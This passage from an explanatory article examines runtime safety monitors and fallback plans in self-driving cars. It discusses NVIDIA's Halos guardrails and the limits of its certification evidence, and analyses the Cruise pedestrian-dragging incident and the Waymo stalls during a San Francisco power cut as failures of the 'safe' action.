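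The safety parts belong to a larger package called Halos. A diagram from NVIDIA (2025) shows the end-to-end model's plan passing through "safety guardrails", after which the car follows either the validated plan or a fallback plan. According to TechDefused, NVIDIA says that a "policy and safety evaluator" selects which of the two driving systems is active at any moment. This evaluator is a Simplex switch. NVIDIA describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, which engineers can analyse more easily than a neural network. In NVIDIA's announcement of Halos, Marco Pavone, the company's lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, says that end-to-end systems rule out the traditional method of designing and verifying a system part by part.

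NVIDIA's evidence is mostly about effort and process. The company lists more than 15,000 engineering years, 7 million lines of safety-assessed code, over 22,000 safety monitors and more than 30 certificates. The testing organisation TÜV SÜD certified the operating system to the strictest level of the car industry's functional-safety standard. That certificate is evidence that the computer will run its programs reliably, but not that the evaluator rejects the right plans or that the fallback plan leads somewhere safe.

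The 7 million lines of code cover far more than the safety check, but a check that depends on a large perception system is harder to verify than Pek and colleagues' prototype modules, which have a few thousand lines.

NVIDIA also says that active safety features contributed to the CLA's five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. These features include collision avoidance, so the rating is some evidence that they work, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of switching between two driving systems. Even a low crash rate on the road wouldn't isolate it, because the human driver, the learned model, the classical system and emergency braking can each prevent the same crash. To separate their effects, a manufacturer would have to publish how often the evaluator rejected a plan and what would probably have happened if the car had followed it.

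### When the safe action was unsafe

A fallback can also cause harm. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over.

Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, in its recall notice that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software was programmed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact, but in this case the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software.

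The failure mainly concerns the match between model and world, one of the three things that "provably safe" can mean. The predicate was reasonable, because a car standing at the kerb is normally safe. But the path to the kerb was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software's estimate of the situation was wrong. The case also shows why a terminal safe set shouldn't always rank the roadside above a stop in the lane. After a collision, the car's sensors may be less trustworthy, and any movement then carries a risk that standing still does not.

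A different weakness appeared on 20 December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco and a number of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in junctions and blocked traffic. By Waymo's account, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and passed more than 7,000 of them that day, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed, and the cars waited.

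Here the predicate accepted a stationary car as safe without adequately accounting for where it had stopped. Several taxis waiting in a junction for a long time can block a fire engine, though one waiting briefly is a minor nuisance. The model's assumption that help would arrive quickly was also wrong, because the power cut created a need for help in hundreds of places at once. A test with one car and one broken traffic light would not have revealed this. Waymo's explanation is the company's own account rather than an investigator's finding, and a failure rate can't be calculated from the figure of 7,000 without the number of cars that got stuck.
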